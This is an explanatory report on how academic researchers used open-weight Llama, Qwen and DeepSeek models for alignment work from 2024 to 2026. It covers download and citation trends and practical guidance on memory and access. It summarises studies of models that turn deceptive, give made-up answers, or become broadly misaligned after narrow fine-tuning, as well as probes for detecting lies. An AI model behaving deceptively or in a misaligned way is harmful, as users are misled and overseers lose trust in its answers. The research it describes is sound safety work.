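# Outside Alignment Research on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek Models

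## Open weights, outside researchers, and the developers who lead or follow

Alignment research studies whether AI models behave as their developers and users intend, and how to correct them when they do not. Some of this work can be done through a chat window. Retraining a model or examining the numbers inside it requires a copy of the model, and the companies with the most capable language models seldom release copies. Between 2024 and 2026, academic and nonprofit researchers ran most of these experiments on models that other companies publish for download: Llama from Meta, an American company, and Qwen and DeepSeek from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. These are outside researchers, who study a model without working for its developer.

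A project at Beihang University in Beijing is typical. Businesses often train a general chat model further on questions from one field, such as medicine or law. The retrained model then tends to give made-up answers where the original would have replied "I don't know". Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. The extra training might destroy whatever inside the model separates questions it can answer from questions it cannot, or the separation might survive but no longer affect the answers. Both explanations predict the same made-up answers, so testing them requires looking inside the model, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers do with GPT or Claude.

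The group worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters and fits on one graphics processor (GPU). They trained it on question-answering data until its honesty dropped, then fitted simple classifiers to the numbers in each of its layers. These classifiers could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and so could classifiers fitted before the extra training. The group then restored the old values of about a fifth of the parameters, those that mattered most for honesty and that the training had disturbed most, and added a small correction. The repair took 256 examples and under four minutes, and by their measure recovered about a third of the lost honesty. They also tried the repair on a second Llama model, two Qwen models and one from the French company Mistral. Every step required more access to the model than a chat window gives.

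### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through its developer's services. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe it as a system that takes in text, processes it in a hidden way and returns text. The hidden part may include filters, web search and instructions that the user never sees, so an odd answer may not come from the language model itself. The developer may also change the system without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of identifying prime numbers, in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn the GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

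The developer of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run, but usually not its training data. Michaelov and colleagues also require the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the probability the model gives to every possible next piece of text. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models are open-weight. Researchers often call them "open source", which is too generous because a fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Lambert (2026), who helped build a fully open model family, gives Pythia and OLMo as examples in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*. Lambert puts NVIDIA's Nemotron between open-weight and fully open, since NVIDIA publishes much of its training data but not all.

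Closed models also differ in how much access they give outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes models that nobody outside the developer can use, models that outsiders can query through a programming interface (an API), such as Claude 4, and models that customers can also retrain through an API, such as GPT-5.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is never sufficient for researchers who want to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, and that an open-weight model is sufficient only sometimes. Open weights are not enough when the explanation depends on how the model was trained. Shi and colleagues caused the dishonesty they studied with data they had chosen, so they could compare the model before and after. If they had found the same dishonesty in Llama as Meta released it, they could have located it in the layers but could not have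 searched Meta's training data for its origin. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly concedes that no one can reproduce a model's training from its weights without the data and code.

### Activations, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights that produce them stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Interpretability researchers examine both the weights and the activations to learn what a model computes.

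Its cheapest tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text or of the model's answer. A close relative is the direction. The researcher averages the activations over two sets of examples, say deceptive and honest answers, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{deceptive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$$

Projecting a new answer's activations onto $d$ gives a score for deception. Researchers can also add $d$ to the activations or remove it while the model runs, and see whether behaviour changes. They usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

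A probe may succeed by picking up something simpler than what it was built to detect. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus write questions that a large Llama model could answer and questions that nobody could. A classifier that saw only the text told the two sets apart 95% of the time. This gives some reason to be cautious about the Beihang probes, since unanswerable questions may simply be worded differently. The repair is better evidence because it changed what the model did.

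Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In the supervised kind the researcher supplies the right answers and the training nudges the weights until the model's output resembles them. Developers do this themselves on a large scale. A base model has had only general pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and an instruct model is the same model after further training to answer requests. (Papers are loose about this. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, write "base model" for whatever they had before their own fine-tuning, which in most cases was an instruct model.)

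Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs a lot of memory. Most outside researchers use low-rank adapters, or LoRA, instead. Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and learns a correction made of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

$$W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

where the rank $r$ is small, often 16 or 32. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32, that means training about 262,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million.

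Fine-tuning with adapters takes less compute than full fine-tuning, but it can change the result. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, here writing insecure code. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same data with both methods, using one GPU for the adapters and eight for full fine-tuning. With adapters, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. These figures don't establish a general rule about adapters, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 24%, and Drake and Eberstadt present their work as a case study of one model family. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*,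 Zolfaghari (2026) found, in models from four families, that an adapter changes the activations in a way that a probe can detect almost perfectly from the first layer, whatever the training data contained. A comparison between a model with an adapter and one without may therefore detect the adapter rather than an effect of the training data.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, without anyone supplying the right answer. Developers use it to turn base models into instruct models, and it is one way they teach a model to decline questions it cannot answer.

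### What researchers do with weights

The best count of such work comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers published between 2019 and 2024 that mention an open-weight model, and found that 258 used one in a way that required its weights. They sorted these uses into seven kinds, with an eighth, prompting, for anything a researcher can do by sending text and reading the reply.

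| Use | What the researcher does | Share of the 258 papers | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen data | 67% | In part |
| Examination | Reads weights, activations or architecture | 27% | In part |
| Compression | Shrinks the model to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modification | Edits layers or changes how the model works | 16% | No |
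| Continued pretraining | Adds general knowledge from large bodies of text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merges models or joins text to images | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measures how models run on different chips | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Sends text and reads the output | Not counted | Yes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. One group in Singapore, for instance, identified the layers that mattered for safety in Llama-2 and Mistral models, then edited those layers to help the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals.

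OpenAI gives outside researchers only limited access for fine-tuning its closed models. In June 2025 its fine-tuning service accepted files of up to 512 megabytes, offered a few settings and reported three statistics about the training run, but gave no access to the model's internals. OpenAI had halved the file limit while the CSET study was under way, which shows how vulnerable a project that relies on such a service can be to changes in its terms. Miller and colleagues also reviewed about 200 papers that mention GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of the 129 that used one of these models, all prompted it and none fine-tuned it. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, all using OpenAI's older GPT-3 generation.

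The sample is too narrow for 258 out of 550 to represent the share of AI research that needs weights. Miller and colleagues chose eight model families by popularity and performance, searched for their names in titles and abstracts, and read at most the 100 most-cited papers for each. Many of the papers they excluded only mentioned a model in passing, and the search missed papers that used Llama without naming it in either. No family in the sample dates from after April 2024. DeepSeek is absent, and only 17 of the 258 entries concern Qwen, compared with 108 for two generations of Llama, so the study predates most of the move towards Chinese models. It also did not single out alignment research. The study does establish a list of uses and which of them a closed model rules out, and those findings do not depend much on the sample.

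### Leading and follower developers

A leading developer's best models are at or near the highest capability at a given date. A follower's best models reach a given capability some months later. Neither label depends on where a company is or whether it publishes weights. From 2024 to 2026, most followers published their weights and most leaders did not, so it is easy to confuse "open" with "behind". But OpenAI, a leading developer, released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 while keeping its best models closed.

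On October 15, 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Its strongest models, called Muse Wonder, remained available only through its own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* (2026) reports that a few days earlier Meta had announced a closed model, which it described as a rival to the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

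The definition classes developers by their best model, open or not. If Meta's description of its closed model is right, Meta counted as a leading developer in October 2026, after years as a follower. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open, the model that outsiders can download, scored 76.4 on a coding test where Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 85, though Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools. A researcher studying a leading developer's open model may therefore not be studying a leading model. Muse Spark Open also had extra safety training to suit it to use outside Meta's services, so a result about its refusals might not hold even for the closed version it came from.

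### Transfer and uptake

That last worry is whether a finding made on one model transfers to another. It is reasonable to hope so, since language models share most of their design, and sometimes it does. Miller and colleagues describe a study of the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" cannot then produce "B is A". The researchers found it in GPT-3, which was closed, and in the first Llama.

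Other findings hold for some model families but not others. Al Zami and colleagues had four models play honest and deceptive characters, took the direction between the two, and used it to detect several kinds of lies. On Llama, Gemma (Google's open-weight family) and Mistral, it ranked lies above honest answers better than probes trained on a single dataset did. It failed on Qwen, even after they wrote new characters that Qwen played far more consistently.

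Sometimes the models differ in degree. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, chose open-weight models because earlier work on emergent misalignment had mostly reported results for closed ones. They mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data and measured how often the model's answers contradicted its own reasoning. They report that Qwen2.5-7B became clearly more deceptive with 2% bad data, and Llama-3.1-8B only with about 30%. The Llama figure is shaky, because the model's deception rate rose from 25.7% to 30.6% at that level but fell back to 26.7% when half the data was bad, which looks more like noise than a threshold.

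A finding from one fine-tuned version of a model can also fail to hold in another. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an OLMo model on insecure code and extracted a "misalignment direction" from it. When they removed that direction from a version of the same model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, its misbehaviour increased. A researcher therefore has to rule out differences in training data before blaming a failed replication on the model family.

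Uptake means that a developer learns of a finding and changes a model, a training method or a test because of it. Citations are weak evidence of uptake. Miller and colleagues describe a 2021 Stanford method for more efficient fine-tuning, first shown on GPT-2, that has more than 4,000 citations. Those citations show influence on other researchers, but they don't establish that any developer changed anything. A faster attention algorithm that university researchers demonstrated on GPT-2 in 2022 comes closer to uptake, because at least seven other papers in the sample ran it.

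Whether a result holds across models and whether developers act on it are separate questions. The reversal curse appeared in models from two developers, but both could have read the study and trained their next models exactly as before. If Meta adopted a lie detector that worked only on Llama, its failure on Qwen would not be a problem for Meta, which does not ship Qwen. The failure would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to learn about language models in general.

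Outside research and developers' work affect each other. A developer has better reason to act on a result that holds across several model families. Once a developer has trained a flaw away, an experiment that used to find it in that family will stop finding it in new releases, so anyone who repeats an old experiment on a newer model should check what the developer changed in between.

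## How research moved from Llama to Qwen and DeepSeek, 2024 to 2026

Researchers soon had many newer models to choose from after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. The timeline of key open-weight models in Lambert's lecture has thirteen later entries up to August 2026, eleven of them from Chinese companies. Researchers took up only a few of the thirteen, and they kept using Llama for longer than the download charts suggest. Most of the evidence is more consistent with researchers adding Qwen alongside Llama than with them replacing Llama.

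### The releases that researchers took up

Llama 3 came out around the time that interpretability methods began to work on large models. Earlier work had often dealt with very small networks, such as ones trained only to do modular arithmetic. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that in mid-2024 sparse autoencoders became able to handle models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into simpler features. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the Beihang group used its 8-billion-parameter version for the work on honesty.

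Lambert also lists the open-weight models that researchers have used most. The only entries after Llama 3 and 3.1 are Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (September 2024), Qwen3 (April 2025) and Qwen3.5 (February 2026). The list omits Llama 4, which came out in the same month as Qwen3, and all of DeepSeek's models. It is one person's judgement, but Lambert, whose own OLMo competes with these models for researchers' attention, has little reason to flatter Alibaba.

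*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the fullest figures on how widely people adopted each release. It ranks the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of May 23, 2026. For each release, the table shows the version in those rankings closest to 8 billion parameters, a size that fits on one GPU.

| Release | Date | Developer | Version | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
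| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Meta | Meta-Llama-3-8B | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Meta | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-8B | 63.0 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 |
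| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.8 |

Nearly two years after its release, the small Llama 3.1 still had more downloads than every Qwen model of similar size. Older models have had longer to collect downloads, so the column doesn't rank models by quality.

Many researchers used DeepSeek's work indirectly, through smaller models based on R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and needs far more memory than a single GPU has. DeepSeek therefore also published smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1 itself. It is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, and another is built on Llama.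 So a paper that reports a result "on DeepSeek-R1" may have tested Qwen weights, and a group that compares the distilled Qwen model with an ordinary one has not really tested two separate families.

Alibaba published no base model for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 or for the largest one. Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that this omission had "important ramifications for research". To tell whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or from later training, researchers need both the base model and the fully trained one.

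By late 2026 the newest large open-weight models came from other Chinese companies. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Few academic groups can run a model like Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. The nonprofit Mozilla judges that most people who hold a copy cannot run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April (Fortune, 2026). In August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models that Fortune (2026) describes as small enough for a laptop. Muse Glimmer is too recent to have had much effect on published research.

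### Downloads and derivatives

Most developers publish their models' weights on Hugging Face, a website that counts how often each model is downloaded. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. They included models that take in and produce text, and excluded image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. Up to July 10, 2025, they used monthly download figures that Hugging Face supplied for six leading developers, with unusual spikes removed. After that, they recorded the download totals themselves every day.

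According to one analysis, Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama 476.0 million. Models under 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of all downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion alone made up a third.

The exact month of the crossing is not very meaningful, because the margin was only half a percent and the method changed within weeks of it. Lambert and Brand stopped removing spikes from the data after July 2025, so some of the growth since then may be growth that the older method would have filtered out. Still, the change applied to both families, and spikes are unlikely to explain a two-to-one lead.

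Cumulative download totals also react slowly, because they include every old download. New derivatives show changes sooner. A derivative is a model that someone has made from another, for example by fine-tuning, and uploaded with a tag naming its parent. Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded copies that merely repackage a model for home computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, the month after the release of Llama 3.1, and had fallen to 11% by February 2026.

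Qwen had 69% of new derivatives that month and Chinese models as a whole had 70%, so nearly all new derivatives of Chinese models were built on Qwen. The 69% may slightly overstate Qwen's usual share, since Qwen3.5 came out that month, but Lambert and Brand put the share at 40% or more from May 2025 on. September 2024, when Qwen2.5 came out, is a more believable start to Qwen's lead than June 2024, when they already describe it as the leading choice for derivatives. Elsewhere they attribute most of the June jump to spam that got through their filter.

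Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, compiled weekly downloads for 851,000 models of every kind up to August 2025 and also found American companies losing ground while Qwen and DeepSeek rose. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as of Llama, in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Many of the people making them were in the West. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#11)*, found that about 60% of the notable open models they had listed came from Western organisations, and that most of those relied on Chinese models.

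The size of the lead depends heavily on what is counted. Stanford researchers found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 and American developers for 15.8%, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. That is a lead of 1.3 percentage points, with about two-thirds of downloads going to models from neither group. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August 2026 that its models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million downloads for Qwen in February 2026, a rate that would give about 0.9 billion over six months. Alibaba counted more than 460 models, perhaps including kinds that Lambert and Brand leave out, and downloads may have grown since February. I don't expect either explanation to account for all of the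 threefold difference.

### Why downloads are a poor measure of research

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. Software companies run automatic tests that download a model afresh each time, and they use the smallest one that will do. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, none above 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads between them, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The count doesn't show how many of those requests came from people, let alone researchers. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but also the best one available.

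Download counts also miss a lot of research. A university group can download Llama once, keep it on a shared server and write ten papers with it. Chinese users often get their models from ModelScope, a separate site. Counts of derivative models are closer to research, since most researchers who need weights fine-tune them, but a group that fits probes to a model's activations has no new model to upload. Interpretability research can therefore be almost invisible in both measures. Miller and colleagues read papers instead because, they said, it is hard to connect Hugging Face data to any real effect on research.

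Usage on hosted services differed from downloads. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to many models, Meta's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, according to Lambert and Brand. OpenRouter supplied data only for the ten most used open models each month, so Meta's models may still have had some use. At the end of 2025, Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family, even though Meta had stopped updating it. DeepSeek's share of the text on OpenRouter peaked at 75.6% in June 2025, but it had far fewer downloads than Llama.

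Lambert and Brand try to correct for the pull of small models with a relative measure. They divide a model's downloads by those of a strong competitor of similar size and the same age:

$$\mathrm{RAM}(m,t)=\frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

Here $D(m,t)$ is the number of downloads of model $m$ in the first $t$ days after release, and $C_{10}(b,t)$ is the tenth-highest number at that age among models in the same size class $b$. A model scores 1 if its downloads equal that tenth-highest number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, in the same class, scored 7.4 after a week and 6.7 after two months. Qwen's lead thus rests on small models, which are the ones most outside researchers can afford to retrain. The score does not account for who downloads the models. Interconnects' *Open Models Dashboard* updates the download and derivative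 counts daily.

### Counting papers instead

Papers, a more direct record, named Llama far more often than Qwen up to 2024. In their search, Miller and colleagues found more than 100 papers with at least two citations for each of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-2 and Falcon, a model family from the United Arab Emirates. They found 35 for the first Qwen, many of them irrelevant, and 11 for Qwen1.5.

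Two later counts seem to disagree about what happened next. According to secondhand summaries, Lambert went through 500,000 papers on the preprint server arXiv in August 2026. About 30% of those from 2024 mentioned an American open model and 10% a Chinese one. For 2026 the shares were 25–30% and about 40%. The other count, Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), is an automatically generated report on 277,735 papers in AI and machine learning from December 2022 to August 24, 2026. It covers only titles and abstracts, and there Llama never lost its lead:

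| Family | Earlier share of papers | Highest quarter | July 1 to August 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.07% (early 2023) | 2.66% (late 2024) | 1.92% |
| Qwen | 0.10% (early 2024) | 1.52% (spring 2026) | 1.30% |
| DeepSeek | 0.21% (late 2024) | 1.89% (spring 2025) | Below 1.30% |

Lambert counted by country and Keenable by family, but that can explain at most a small part of the difference. Even grouped by country, the American families were ahead in titles and abstracts in the summer of 2026. Llama, Google's Gemma (0.88%) and OLMo (0.18%) add up to just under 3%, while Qwen and DeepSeek together reach at most 2.6%.

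Where the model's name appears in a paper matters more. Shares of 30 or 40% almost certainly come from full-text searches, since Llama never appeared in more than 3% of titles and abstracts. Researchers usually name a model in the abstract when it is part of what is new, as when they adapt Llama to a new language. If they use Qwen because it is convenient, they can write "open-weight models" in the abstract and name Qwen only in the methods section. If Qwen became the routine choice, its name would probably spread through the body of papers well before it caught up in abstracts.

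Full-text counts have the opposite weakness of including papers that do not study the model. For example, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audits how far published evaluations trail the best AI models. It used a DeepSeek model to read the titles and abstracts of 112,303 papers, because that model cost about 7% as much per token as the OpenAI model originally planned. The paper's abstract names neither DeepSeek nor Llama, but a full-text search would find DeepSeek as a research tool and Llama in a list of search terms.

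So both counts can be right, and both show Chinese models gaining. Lambert's figures also provide the best evidence that researchers didn't simply switch from American to Chinese models. The Chinese share quadrupled in two years, while the American share fell by at most five points. Since one paper can mention models from both countries, most likely many researchers who would once have mentioned only Llama now mention Qwen as well.

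National loyalty explains little of this shift. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that WIRED analysed more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that Llama played a key part in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions and Qwen in more than 60 with American authors.

### Alignment studies

These counts cover machine learning in general and don't separate out alignment research. Alignment researchers might well choose models differently, because they need weights more often than people who only prompt models, and they have reason to stay with a model that earlier studies used so that results can be compared.

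The table lists five alignment experiments already discussed for their findings on honesty, deception and emergent misalignment. They are neither a census nor a random sample.

| Study | Year | Subject | Models in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 2025 | Lost honesty after fine-tuning | Two Llama, two Qwen, one Mistral |
| Hu and colleagues | 2025 | Deception after training on bad data | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
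| Al Zami and colleagues | 2026 | Detecting lies from activations | Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen |
| Drake and Eberstadt | 2026 | Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | Moving a misalignment direction between fine-tuned versions | An OLMo model |

Four of the five papers use Qwen, and three of those also use Llama. We would expect this if researchers had added Qwen while continuing to use Llama, though five papers could easily show this pattern by chance. None of the experiments used a DeepSeek model, which fits DeepSeek's absence from Lambert's list of research models.

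Some studies used older model versions after newer ones were available. Drake and Eberstadt's 2026 paper used a Qwen2.5 model from September 2024, although Qwen3 had been out since April 2025. Two of the 2025 studies used Llama-3.1-8B, which dates from July 2024. Staying with an older model lets researchers compare new results with earlier ones, but the new results describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

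### How far the tested models trail the best ones

Gringras and Salahshoor measured a similar lag in another part of the literature. From 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, they kept 18,574 that test a named language model on practical work. About a third were in medicine, and the rest covered law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a mix of other fields, but not alignment research.

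They rated models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Each paper's gap is

$$\text{gap}=\text{ECI}(\text{best public model at the time})-\text{ECI}(\text{best model in the paper})$$

Among the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated, the median paper trailed by 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 149.9. The gap was also widening by about 4 points a year. Even in 2026, the best model in about one in twenty papers was GPT-3.5 or older.

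The median gap of 10.45 points is probably too high. Measuring the gap requires knowing which model was best when the researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the audit could read gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the tested model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record their test dates may also be more careful to use recent models, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 3.52 and 10.45. Papers that say only "ChatGPT" cause a smaller problem. The audit treats them as tests of GPT-3.5, and a more generous reading that considers the date lowers the median to 9.01.

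The audit's search terms included Llama and Mistral but not Qwen or DeepSeek. This probably made it miss few papers, since "LLM" and "large language model" were also search terms. It missed more papers because they used none of the terms. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate, from a sample of what they had missed, that they caught about 60% of the relevant papers.

The 10 points do not carry over to alignment research. A doctor testing a chatbot could usually have paid for a better one, but a researcher who needs activations cannot get them from GPT or Claude at any price, so the relevant comparison is with the best model whose weights the researcher can run. Mozilla's figures from September 2026, as reported by Tom's Hardware, put the best open-weight models about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones in the length of task they can complete. That estimate assumes someone else hosts the model.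 On a separate capability score, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the gap.

In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. This finding is relevant to alignment papers. If a paper tests one 8-billion-parameter Llama from 2024 and reports that "language models" lose their honesty, it generalizes both from one family to the others and from a small, old model to the best current ones.

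## Choosing a model for an alignment experiment

Choosing a model by elimination is safer than using the one from the last paper on the topic, as researchers often do. The access an experiment requires and the memory available rule out many models immediately. After that, the choice depends on which versions the developer published, which interpretability tools exist, what the licence permits, and whether anyone needs to see the training data.

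### Access

Prompting works on almost any model. Fine-tuning requires the weights or a hosted training service, and working with activations requires the weights on a machine the researcher controls.

One study can use several levels of access. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting honest answers from Chinese models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They used probes, fine-tuning and edited activations only on two Qwen3 models small enough for a single GPU, and tried only prompting on three much larger models. One of their prompting methods still needed more access than a chat window gives, because it removed the markers separating the user's turn from the model's and had the model continue plain text.

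### Memory

The memory that a model's weights occupy follows from two numbers:

$$\text{memory in GB}=\frac{\text{parameters in billions}\times\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding them to 4 bits, a form of quantization, cuts the memory they need to a quarter. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, and a typical server holds eight, for a total of 640 GB.

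| Parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits | One 80 GB GPU | One 640 GB server | Hosted training service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Probes and adapters at 16 bits | Full fine-tuning | Convenient, seldom necessary |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 4 bits only | Probes and adapters at 16 bits | Saves buying or renting a server |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | Does not fit | 4 bits only | Often the only affordable way to train |

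These figures cover only the weights. A running model also keeps intermediate results in memory for each token, which for Llama-3.1-8B take about 13 GB per 100,000 tokens. Each layer of that model outputs 4,096 numbers per token, so saving one layer's activations to disk at 16 bits takes 819 GB for 100 million tokens.

Training needs more memory. Full fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores a gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages with each weight. That makes 128 GB for 8 billion parameters and 1,120 GB for 70 billion, more than the server has. LoRA needs these 16 or so bytes per parameter only for the adapter. A rank-32 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 84 million parameters and adds roughly 1.3 GB, plus working memory. This is why Drake and Eberstadt could train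 adapters for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on one GPU but used eight for full fine-tuning.

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits changes its activations, so a probe result describes the rounded model and may not hold for the original. For interpretability work, a group with one GPU may do better with a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits (64 GB) than with a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

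A hosted service removes the memory limit for fine-tuning but usually does not give access to activations. If the model is open-weight and the group can download its adapter, the group can still rent a server for a few hours and examine the fine-tuned model there, which no customer can do with a fine-tuned GPT.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need all their memory

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. A model without this division is called dense. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, but the 37 billion change from token to token, so R1 needs more memory than the 74 GB that 37 billion parameters take up at 16 bits.

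OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses 4 for each token, according to *RouterInterp* (2026), a study of what such routers respond to. If the router chose evenly and independently, the chance that a given expert stayed idle for $n$ tokens would be

$$\left(\tfrac{28}{32}\right)^{n}$$

or 7% after 20 tokens and about 0.1% after 50. Real routers have preferences, but a paragraph or two of text will still call on most experts in every layer. A computer can keep idle experts in ordinary memory and copy them to the GPU when the router picks them, at a heavy cost in speed. Mixture-of-experts models therefore save computation but not memory.

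### Which versions exist

Several popular models have no public base version, including Qwen3-32B, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 3.3. Experiments that compare pretraining with later training need a different model.

Reasoning models can make it harder to test methods that supply the first words of the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one of the two small models in the censorship study, wrote out its reasoning even when the researchers inserted the marker that should have ended it.

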